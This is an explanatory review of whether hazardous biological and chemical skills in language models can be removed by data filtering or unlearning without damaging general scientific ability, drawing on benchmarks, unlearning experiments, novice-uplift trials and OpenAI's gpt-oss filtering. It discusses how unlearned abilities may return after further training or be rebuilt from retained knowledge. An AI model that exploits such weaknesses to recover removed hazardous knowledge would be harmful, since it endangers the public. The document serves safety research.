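# Are Hazardous Scientific Skills Separable from General Reasoning in Language Models?

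## The argument and what would refute it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, its training data, to predict the next word. It can then answer questions, write code and help with laboratory work. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Some of the training data concerns biology and chemistry, so a model that helps a student plan an experiment may also help someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers call such knowledge dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

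Developers commonly respond by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by screening what users ask, but both measures leave the knowledge in the weights. Some researchers instead propose data filtering, which removes selected text from the training data before training begins, or unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first, large round of training, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards. This is the main reason to filter the data before training.

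### The objection in steps

A common reply is that neither method can work without ruining the model for science. Someone building a weapon would want a model to read protocols, debug experiments and synthesise literature, and every legitimate scientist wants the same. The inseparability objection is the claim that removing hazardous scientific skill from a model must also remove the general skill legitimate scientists use. As an argument it runs like this:

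1. A model helps with a harmful project by reading protocols, finding out why experiments fail and drawing together published work.
2. Legitimate scientists need help with the same kinds of task.
3. Inside the model, one general ability does this work for both, and with that ability the model can rebuild particular facts it has lost.
4. Therefore any change that makes the model useless for harm also makes it useless for science.

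Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the academic version of the argument in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which distinguishes knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge is typically local, such as a specific fact or pattern, while a capability arises when many pieces of knowledge interact, possibly across several fields, and is therefore spread through the weights. They argue that a harmful capability can therefore emerge from pieces that are each harmless, so a developer who searches for dangerous pieces to delete may find none. They conclude that unlearning is much better suited to deleting identifiable data, such as personal information, than to controlling what a model can do. This is reasoning about how models probably work, and the paper reports no experiment of its own to support it.

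More than a year later, Casper and colleagues still list the matter as open. They ask whether filtering can limit unsafe capabilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, and whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that passes the filter. Their example of intertwined capabilities is offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, for which they cite Barez and colleagues. For biology, though, they report that filtering has significantly reduced what models know about risk-related topics. People also raise the objection less formally, for instance on the discussion forum LessWrong.

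The argument combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The shared-task claim is that harmful and legitimate projects consist of the same kinds of task. The shared-mechanism claim is that one set of internal computations in the model serves both kinds of project. The reconstruction claim is that a capable model can work out removed knowledge from the knowledge that remains. People who raise the objection often argue for the shared-task claim, the easiest to believe, and then draw a conclusion that it doesn't support on its own, since two projects can call for the same kinds of task and still depend on different facts.

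### A reaction that yields no product

Ordinary laboratory work shows how skill differs from factual knowledge. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark where copying should start, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase makes the copies while a machine repeatedly heats and cools the mixture. Suppose an ecologist wants to know which insects a bird has eaten. She extracts DNA from its droppings, runs PCR and checks a gel for the product, which should appear as a band. No band appears, so she asks a model for help.

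| Step | What it establishes | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the protocol again | Every ingredient went in and none was out of date | General skill |
| Look at the controls | Known good DNA gave a band and plain water gave none, so the reagents work and are clean | General logic |
| Add a known piece of DNA to the bird sample | The known piece fails to copy as well, so something in the sample is blocking the reaction | General logic |
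| Search the literature for the culprit | The white part of bird droppings contains uric acid, which inhibits copying | A fact about this sample |
| Choose a remedy | Leave out the white part, or change to an enzyme that tolerates the sample | Facts about the sample and the enzyme |
| Run it again, changing one thing at a time | Which remedy worked | General logic |

The logical steps would be much the same for diagnosing a broken car or a failing computer program. *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples*, a published protocol for this kind of study, calls for both controls and advises researchers to work out the reaction conditions on clean DNA before trying droppings, so that a failure has fewer possible causes. *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a yeast protocol, traces a missing band to the wrong amount of DNA or to missing or expired ingredients.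 A careful reader who knows little biology could follow either protocol's advice.

But good experimental habits alone could not give anyone facts such as how much blood a polymerase tolerates. *PCR inhibition in qPCR, dPCR and MPS* (Sidstedt, Rådström and Hedman, 2020), a review of substances that block the reaction, reports that the widely used *Taq* polymerase stops completely when blood makes up 0.004% of the mixture, while polymerases from two related bacteria work undisturbed at 20%, a concentration five thousand times higher. Sound reasoning can even give the wrong number. Each molecule of haemoglobin, the red pigment of blood, contains four units of haematin, so if haematin did all the damage, stopping the reaction should take four times as much haematin as haemoglobin. It took more than six times as much, 3,000 micromoles per litre of haematin compared with 470 of haemoglobin.

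Some of what the ecologist needs to know is neither logic nor specific to birds. If the reaction gives too little product, one standard move is to lower the temperature at which the primers attach, and if it gives unwanted products, to raise it. *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* describes this as a general way to troubleshoot. A person has to learn the rule, and molecular biologists of every sort rely on it. A great deal of scientific competence consists of such knowledge, and the objection is strongest here because a developer who removed it would hurt everyone who relies on it.

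The domain-specific residue is the part of hazardous performance that depends on hazard-specific knowledge and could be removed without changing general ability. Its counterpart in the harmless example about bird droppings would be the facts about uric acid and the tolerant enzymes. The size of the residue in a hazardous project has to be measured and cannot be inferred from that example.

### Success as a product

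The simplest model of the situation treats success as a product:

success = general skill × specific knowledge

Suppose general skill and specific knowledge each range from 0 to 1, and success is their product. In an invented example, a model has general skill of 0.9 and specific knowledge of 0.8 for both a hazardous project and a legitimate one, so its success on each is 0.72. If a developer removes most of the hazard-specific facts, knowledge for the hazardous project drops to 0.1 and success there falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Success on the legitimate project stays at 0.72. Removal works in this example even though both projects rely on the same general skill, which the developer left unchanged.

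The objection would be right if the only way to remove hazardous skill were to cut general skill. To bring the hazardous project down to 0.09 that way, the developer would have to reduce general skill from 0.9 to about 0.11, which would also bring the legitimate project down to 0.09.

Multiplication is an assumption that suits a project in which one missing fact can stop everything, as the uric acid stopped the copying. Where general skill can make up for missing knowledge, an average would be a better description, and the same removal would only lower success from 0.85 to 0.5. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A step that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in five independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, provided the person can tell when it has failed. General debugging skill lets a person tell when and why something has failed.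 The product therefore understates what a good debugger can do without the facts when attempts are quick, and it is more accurate when each attempt takes a week.

Even on the multiplicative model, removal can fail or cost too much in three situations.

Scientists may need the deleted facts too. If removing them cut knowledge for legitimate work from 0.8 to 0.4, success at that work would halve to 0.36. Developers face this choice. The WMDP benchmark paper, which introduces a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, applied unlearning to biology but not to chemistry. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering makes a more durable safeguard than filtering niche topics, which gives developers a reason to remove more than they would like.

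The specific knowledge may also be easy to look up. If a search restores knowledge for the hazardous project to 0.7, success returns to 0.63 and the deletion has had little effect. It is unclear whether a model with no knowledge of a field can search it well. Human experts find answers in their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

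Finally, the model may use its general skill to work out the specific knowledge, in which case the two factors are no longer independent. Deletion then becomes less effective as reasoning improves, and a result from last year's models may not hold for this year's.

### Measuring what a model has lost

An unlearning experiment starts from two collections of text. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Training then minimises a sum, which Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write as

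L(unlearn) = L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

The first term is large while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, and the second grows as the model loses useful ability. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If the shared-mechanism claim held without exception, no value of λ would make both terms small.

Researchers cannot responsibly publish a test of weapon-building skill, so they use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge or skills close to the hazardous kind. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that the developers of one such benchmark, WMDP, removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. A lower WMDP score is direct evidence that a model has lost neighbouring knowledge, but researchers have to infer that it has also lost the hazardous skill.

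WMDP is multiple-choice, and on questions with four options a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right. The fair measure is therefore the score above chance, accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. To compare a model before and after removal, one divides:

ratio = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

A ratio of 1 means the model has lost nothing, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. For example, if a model fell from 65% to 35% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, its raw accuracy would drop by a little under half, but its score above chance would fall from 40 points to 10. The ratio would be 0.25, meaning the model had lost three quarters of its measurable knowledge.

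The experimenter needs one ratio for hazardous science and one for legitimate science. If the developer could only cut a shared general skill, both ratios should fall. If the developer has cut hazard-specific knowledge, the hazardous ratio should fall while the legitimate one stays near 1. Barez and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods mask an ability without eliminating it, and that it can return after a little further training. A low ratio at the time of the experiment may therefore reflect hidden knowledge, in which case it would be little evidence that anyone can remove that knowledge.

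### Evidence for and against each claim

To support the shared-task claim, someone would have to break harmful and legitimate projects into steps and show that the steps match. A hazardous step with no legitimate counterpart would count against it. The result depends heavily on how finely the steps are described. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, defines a dual-use concept as a high-level capability whose harm depends on the context, and its labelling instructions put a request to get past a firewall under "computer networks". Almost everything is shared at that level of generality, but not at a more specific level, where the ecologist has to know about uric acid. The same instructions exclude concepts for which even seeking information can be risky, so *ConceptGuard* evidently treats some topics as not shared.

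The shared-mechanism claim can be tested fairly cleanly. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) hypothesizes that disrupting the parts of a model that recall facts should damage recall but leave reasoning intact, and that disrupting the parts that reason should damage reasoning but leave recall intact. If disrupting either set of parts always damaged both abilities, the claim would be well supported.

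*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons to expect hazardous skills to be hard to separate from general ones. Harmful and benign requests use the same technical vocabulary. A model's early and middle layers build general representations that serve both kinds of request. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share neurons, and a change aimed at one concept can damage others that use the same neurons.

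Ronchetti then ran harmless scientific questions, matched to hazardous ones, through four small models and recorded the internal signals. In the last quarter of the layers, 8% of the available dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in those signals on average, so he could confine his changes to the other 92%. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from complying with 22.5% of hazardous requests to 3.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the matched harmless questions. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict shared-mechanism claim.

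The other results are less tidy. In Gemma-3-4B the same method only brought compliance down from 30.6% to 23.3%.

Ronchetti tested a second version of the method on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP. It lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 31.5% in Granite and from 41.1% to 39.1% in Gemma. With chance at 25%, the ratio of above-chance accuracy after the edit to that before it is about 0.49 for Granite and 0.88 for Gemma. Having free dimensions to edit is evidently not enough, because an edit that stays out of the benign dimensions can only remove hazardous skill that lies outside them, and in Gemma much of that skill may lie inside them. There are also fewer free dimensions under a stricter standard. When Ronchetti required the benign dimensions to cover 99% of the variation on large sets of questions, between 27% and 73% of the dimensions remained free.

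Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the first half of the recall-and-reasoning test in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They looked for directions in the weights that matter little across the training data as a whole, on the theory that a model uses these to recite particular passages. They then deleted these directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly documented model. Recitation of memorised text fell to 3–16% of its former level. The model kept 74–86% of its accuracy on questions answered from memory, 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, and 95–106% on logical reasoning. Recall of rare facts fell far more than recall of common ones, which is encouraging for removal if hazard-specific details are rare in the training text.

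Arithmetic, which most people would consider a general skill, fell to 66–74%. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem about sheep in the same words as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. General skill apparently has several components, some of them closely tied to memory. The evidence on where models store facts is also mixed. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work that places facts in the lower and middle layers and multi-step reasoning in the upper ones, but Merullo and colleagues damaged recall by editing layers 23 to 25.

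The reconstruction claim would gain support if models recovered deleted knowledge without looking it up, and did so more often as their reasoning improved. Rare recovery in strong reasoners would weaken it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) builds a benchmark around the worry that deleting "p implies r" achieves nothing if the model still knows that p implies q and that q implies r. For example, a model that had lost the advice to discard the white part of bird droppings could recover it if it still knew that the white part is uric acid and that uric acid inhibits the reaction.

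Zhao and colleagues used harmless material to test whether models can recover missing knowledge that takes longer reasoning to work out. They made three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (weights) unlearn 20 classic computer science algorithms, one at a time, and then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. Without hints, nine of the algorithms were not recovered by any model. Recovery depended mostly on difficulty. Of the 12 algorithms rated easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the six hardest were. With step-by-step hints, two of the models could recover every algorithm, so they had kept the ability to use the knowledge after losing it.

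In the same experiment, one of the models received comments on its failures and tried again. Its average success rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1%, but it still recovered only half of the algorithms, so the extra attempts helped with those it could already recover.

These results weaken the reconstruction claim but do not refute it. The models are small, and much stronger reasoners exist. Unlearning may have left traces that made recovery easier, but it also did some general damage that made recovery harder. Gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. Algorithms are also unusually easy to reconstruct, since a model can derive one from the problem and check it on a computer in seconds. It cannot use a computer to check how much blood *Taq* polymerase will tolerate. It needs a source or a laboratory for facts of that kind, unless the knowledge it has kept contains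 the answer.

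## Laboratory tests: do ordinary and pathogen-related skills rise together?

The easiest evidence to gather on separability comes from existing models. If one general ability underlies both harmless and hazardous projects, a model that improves at ordinary laboratory questions should improve by about as much at questions about dangerous pathogens. Developers now publish both kinds of score for the same models, so this prediction is easy to check, but the result is harder to interpret.

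### Tests of the three skills

ProtocolQA tests the first skill the objection names, reading protocols. It is part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of tests of practical biology research. The question writers took published protocols and introduced an error into each by changing or removing a step. The model reads the faulty protocol and a description of the disappointing result, then chooses the correction from several options. In a harmless example, a protocol might tell a student to grow gut bacteria overnight in a refrigerator, and the question would describe an empty plate the next morning.

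LitQA2, from the same collection, tests whether a model can find a research paper and read it closely. Each question concerns a detail that normally appears in only one paper. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four models on both tests. All four scored below human experts on ProtocolQA. On LitQA2 their scores rose sharply once they could use a search tool, and it was the only LAB-Bench task in the report on which at least one model matched or beat the experts. This matters for removal because search supplied specific knowledge that the models lacked. However, Meta had stocked the tool's library with every paper the questions draw on, which made searching it much easier than searching the open web.

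Models have since come close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, or passed human experts. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) has harder versions of its tasks, in which the model writes its own answer. ProtocolQA2 has 125 questions on longer protocols, in which the model must name the single fault that explains the result, and LitQA3 has 168 questions. On the types of task that both benchmarks cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. The largest drops came when a model had to find the right source and then the right figure or table in it, so literature work seems to depend heavily on retrieval as well as reasoning.

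Three debugging tests share a format, so they are the most useful for comparing ordinary with pathogen-related skill. They come from SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risk. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), the ordinary test of the three, has 200 questions about routine techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions in its full form, some with images, about practical work with viruses. It excludes both general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), the closest of the three to hazardous skill, has 100 questions about laboratory work with influenza viruses, coronaviruses, poxviruses and other human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a particular concern.

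Each question presents four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Guessing therefore adds little to raw accuracy, whereas it would score about 25% on four-option tests such as WMDP. Because a single error loses all credit for a question, a doubled score can reflect a fairly modest improvement in knowledge. If a question has five statements and a model judges each independently, it must judge about 79% of statements correctly to get 31% of such questions right, and about 91% to get 61% right.

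The same severity helps explain why the expert scores look so low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio generally gave them questions from their own field. The usual reference scores for experts are 33% on MBCT, 31% on HPCT and 22% on VCT.

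Protocol reading has only rough pathogen-related counterparts, and LitQA2 has none. A direct comparison is therefore possible mainly for debugging.

### Four models from one report

Code World Model (CWM) is a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta for writing and reasoning about code. Before releasing it, Meta compared it with three other open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals. BioLP-Bench also tests whether a model can find planted faults in common laboratory protocols, but the model has to write the answer.

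| | MBCT (ordinary) | VCT (virology) | HPCT (pathogens) | BioLP-Bench (ordinary protocols) | WMDP biology (hazard-related) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 86.3 ± 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 86.4 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 38.5 ± 6.8 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 12.5 ± 2.3 | 83.2 ± 2.0 |
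| CWM | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 78.1 ± 2.3 |
| Human experts | 33 | 22 | 31 | | |

The first three columns fit the objection. All three tests rank the models in the same order, which would happen only once in 576 times if the orders were random. The gap between the weakest and strongest models is also similar, at 14.7 points on MBCT and 16.9 on both VCT and HPCT. Some of the agreement may come from the shared format, since a model that is careful about selecting every true statement will do better on all three. The margins of error are also wide enough that most neighbouring models could swap places.

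The last two columns are harder to reconcile with a single shared ability. CWM found more faults in ordinary protocols than Qwen3-Coder did (17.7% against 12.5%) but scored lower on the hazard-related biology in WMDP (78.1% against 83.2%). The confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. Qwen3-Coder, which came last on ordinary protocol faults, came first on a private Meta test about protocols for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, although its lead was well within the margin of error.

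Such a reversal would be hard to explain if the skills were strictly inseparable. However, one test is multiple-choice and the other requires a written answer, so the difference in format could partly explain the reversal. Different companies also trained the two models on different data. Their different mixes of skills do not show that a developer could change the mix in one model at will.

### Beam's high pathogen score

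Beam, released in 2026, is Reflection AI's first open-weight model and has about 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, one of the strongest. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, consists of free-answer questions on advanced biology that require rare expert knowledge.

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Kimi K3 | Expert reference |
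|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
| VCT, text questions only | 52.0% | tied 3rd | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| HPCT | 61% | 1st | 60% | 31% |

Beam's score on HPCT was almost double the expert reference, and every other model in the comparison also beat the experts, with scores of 48.3% or higher. At this coarse level, ordinary and pathogen-related skills have risen together. But Beam ranked in the middle of the models on both tests of general biology and at or near the top on both tests of work with viruses and other pathogens.

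Only one percentage point separated the top five models on HPCT, so first place means little. Kimi K3 led Beam by 10.8 points on MBCT but trailed it by 1 on HPCT, so the gap between them shifted by 11.8 points. One test had 200 questions and the other had 100, which gives that shift a standard error of roughly 8.5 points if the four scores are treated as independent. The true error should be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. Even so, Beam's results are only weak evidence that pathogen-related skill is partly separate from ordinary laboratory skill.

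Beam's score also doesn't show what happens when a developer removes hazardous biological knowledge, because Reflection AI does not appear to have tried. The company describes safety filtering for duplicate text, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, but lists no filter for biology. It did exclude operational material on cyberattacks, and it describes filtering tailored to individual harms as something for future models. Beam's 61% is best read as the score of a strong model whose developer did not filter out biology.

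Beam did much worse on WMDP's chemistry questions, scoring 62.4% where the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. It scored 37.4 points above chance, against 53.2 for the leader, GLM-5.3. This does not prove that hazardous knowledge can lag behind scientific skill, because models have advanced in chemistry and biology at different times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders on its biology questions in 2024, and says chemistry has been catching up since.

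The tests also differed in procedure. On the biology tests, Reflection AI let each model reason at its highest setting before answering. On the chemistry test, it recorded which of the letters A to D the model rated most probable as the next piece of text, without letting the model reason first. A model that relies on reasoning would score lower under that procedure, so the low score may reflect weaker immediate recall, weaker chemistry skills, or both.

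Comparisons between developers' reports need even more caution, because differences in the questions used can change a model's score even when its skill is the same. Meta used 101 text questions from VCT, and Reflection AI used 107 from a later release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the reports on two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, used an early variant of VCT with slightly different questions.

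A different problem is that refusals can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 56.2% on MBCT, 52.0% on the full VCT and 64.7% on HPCT, above every expert who had taken the tests. It refused almost nothing, whereas Claude Opus 4 had refused more than half of MBCT and over 90% of HPCT. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would suggest that Claude Opus 4 had lost its knowledge of pathogens while keeping more of its ordinary biology, when it may only have declined to share what it knew. Leaving out refused questions doesn't fully solve this, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the rest. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on MBCT, VCT or HPCT, but every model scored above 48% on HPCT, so refusals cannot have been very common.

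### Correlations across many models

Four models, or even 13, are few for judging whether two scores rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a larger sample of 26 chat models to find out which safety benchmarks merely measure how capable a model is. They collected the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and logic, and put the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and the researchers used each model's score on it as a measure of general capability.

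Ren and colleagues next calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability and their scores on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For WMDP, the correlations were −0.875 in biology, −0.811 in chemistry and −0.860 in cybersecurity. They are negative only because the team scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, which for WMDP meant fewer right answers. More capable models therefore knew more hazard-related biology, with a correlation of about 0.88 between capability and right answers. For comparison, the team cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing.

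Two features of the study push the correlation up. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that, and almost any two tests of knowledge will rank models similarly when their sizes differ so much. The measure of general capability was also partly a measure of knowledge, since it included medical exam questions and a broad test of academic subjects. The correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that hazard-related knowledge rose with general knowledge and reasoning combined, but not whether it rose with reasoning alone.

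The models in that study are now far behind the frontier, so its result is best treated as historical. Newer figures point the same way but don't replace it. SecureBio tracks more than three years of models from nine companies on over a dozen measures and combines them into a "Bio Capabilities Index", which suggests that scores on the underlying tests broadly rise and fall together. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher showed an early version of the tracker in which scores were rising on every biology test and many of the tests were close to their ceiling. However, rising averages are weaker evidence than a correlation, because scores on two tests can both rise from year to year even if the models from any one year rank differently on each test.

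The scores in Meta's table give a correlation across its four models of 0.96 between MBCT and HPCT, and of 0.27 between BioLP-Bench and WMDP biology. Four models are far too few for either number to be strong evidence on its own, but the gap between them suggests that whether the skills appear to rise together depends a good deal on which ordinary test is compared with which hazardous one.

### Why correlation cannot establish the objection

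A developer who trains a larger model on more text gives it more of nearly everything, including reasoning, routine laboratory knowledge and knowledge of pathogens. Scores on all three would therefore rise together even if the model stored each kind of knowledge in a separate place. Similarly, large public libraries own more novels and more cookery books than small ones, so the two numbers correlate strongly across a country's libraries, but a librarian can still remove every cookery book without touching a novel.

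The product formula, success = general skill × specific knowledge, shows how two skills can be perfectly correlated across models and still be separable. Suppose three models have general skill of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and specific knowledge of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same for an ordinary project and a hazardous one. Their success is then 0.20, 0.42 and 0.72 on both projects, a correlation of 1. The strongest of the three is the model from the earlier example, in which removing most of the hazard-specific facts cut success on the hazardous project to 0.09 and left success on the ordinary one at 0.72.

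A high correlation gives the objection some support, because finding no relation between the scores of many comparable models would have counted heavily against the shared-mechanism claim. But a defender of removal also expects a high correlation, for the reason given in the library example, so it does little to decide between the two views. The exceptions are more informative. CWM and Qwen3-Coder, for example, reverse order between an ordinary skill and a hazardous kind of knowledge, which is hard to explain if a single ability produces both scores.

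Establishing the objection requires an experiment that reduces hazardous knowledge in one model, or in one of two copies trained alike, and tests whether ordinary scientific skill falls with it. OpenAI came close to this when it halved the biology data for its gpt-oss models, and WMDP came close when it made a model unlearn biology but left chemistry alone. Such an experiment holds the common cause fixed, because the model's size and the rest of its training do not change. If ordinary skill fell as fast as hazardous skill whatever method the developer tried, that would be evidence for the objection that comparisons between models cannot provide.

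### From written answers to laboratory work

All of these tests score a model's written answers. People worry about hazardous skill because of what someone might do in a laboratory, and those scores don't reliably predict that.

Models help novices a lot on written tests. Zhang and colleagues gave difficult biology questions to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. With only the internet, these novices scored 10.4% on HPCT and 5.1% on VCT. With access to several leading models of mid-2025, they scored 41.3% and 27.7%, more than the experts scored on either test. On MBCT, the ordinary test, novices with models scored 25.3%, still below the experts' 32.5%. This is surprising, because if pathogen-related skill were just ordinary skill plus some extra facts, we would expect novices to catch up with experts on the ordinary test first. Only ten people worked on these tests,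 so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The largest laboratory trial so far gave a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks without human teaching. The tasks included using a pipette, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers chose the models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA and VCT, and the developers' safety screens were off.

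Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models did better on cell culture, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a result just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

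Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results comes from what the benchmarks leave out. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because sterile technique and what healthy cells look like are easier to learn from a video. The benchmark questions were also written by experts, who used technical language and had already picked out the relevant details. A novice in the laboratory has to notice what matters, put it into words and recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as other participants' requests.

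The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old, and their successors are considerably stronger. However, a small study of Beam suggests that a gap remains between test scores and useful help. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a hazardous virology project, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against a list of necessary elements, and 17 of the 20 received zero, although both models answer about 60% of HPCT questions correctly. Nearly all the points in the Kimi K3 group came from one person.

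Hong and colleagues' trial supports the objection on the shared-task claim. Its safe stand-in for a hazardous workflow consisted entirely of techniques that ordinary laboratories use every day. At the level of technique, then, much of the work is the same. But the trial did not test knowledge that applies only to dangerous organisms, because participants grew a standard cell line and made a harmless virus.

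The laboratory results make the benefit of removing hazardous skill harder to measure than the drawbacks. If a developer's intervention lowers a model's HPCT score from 61% to 30%, the model has lost a good deal of knowledge about pathogens. But we don't know how much less it would help a novice in the laboratory, because nobody has shown that a model scoring 61% helps a novice much. A trained biologist, who can judge an answer and already has the manual skill, might gain far more from the model and so lose more by the removal, but Hong and colleagues' trial did not include any trained biologists.

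## gpt-oss: half the biology text, no visible loss in biology

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can retrain such models, so refusals alone offer limited protection, and OpenAI had also reduced the biology in their training data. It compared the larger model (gpt-oss for short) with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut, and the two did about equally well on biology. This came closer to showing what happens when a developer removes biology than comparisons between models trained on different data, which can't show it.

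### The cut and the comparison

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes to the training data. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, whether or not the text was hazardous.

o4-mini kept the biology text that gpt-oss lost, but it may have had similar hazard filters. GPT-4o came out before it, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* describes filtering the training data to "mitigate potential risks". The comparison is therefore mainly a test of the halving and reveals little about the hazard filters.

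Wallace and colleagues used versions of both models that OpenAI had trained to answer instead of refusing, so that refusals would not be mistaken for ignorance. The two models scored similarly on biology tests and general benchmarks, though the team had expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In OpenAI's figures for the released models, given in per cent, the two were close on some measures but not on others. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Open models* page and the last two from its *gpt-oss* model card.

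| Test | What it covers | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, including biology | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.9 | 99.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, without web access | 16.8 | 23.4 |
| PersonQA | Facts about people, without web access | 29.8 | 35.6 |

gpt-oss was almost as good as o4-mini at mathematics and science but answered 28% fewer of the SimpleQA questions correctly. OpenAI puts this down to size, since smaller models know less about the world. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a review published days after the release, also found the models good at reasoning but with "very little inherent world knowledge". Yet gpt-oss kept up on biology, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that it beat o4-mini on questions about health. Either the biology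 tests demanded few obscure facts or the model had some way to make up for not knowing them.

### Debugging stayed below the experts

OpenAI trained an internal copy of gpt-oss further on biology, including protocol debugging, to estimate how capable someone else could make the model. The copy still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

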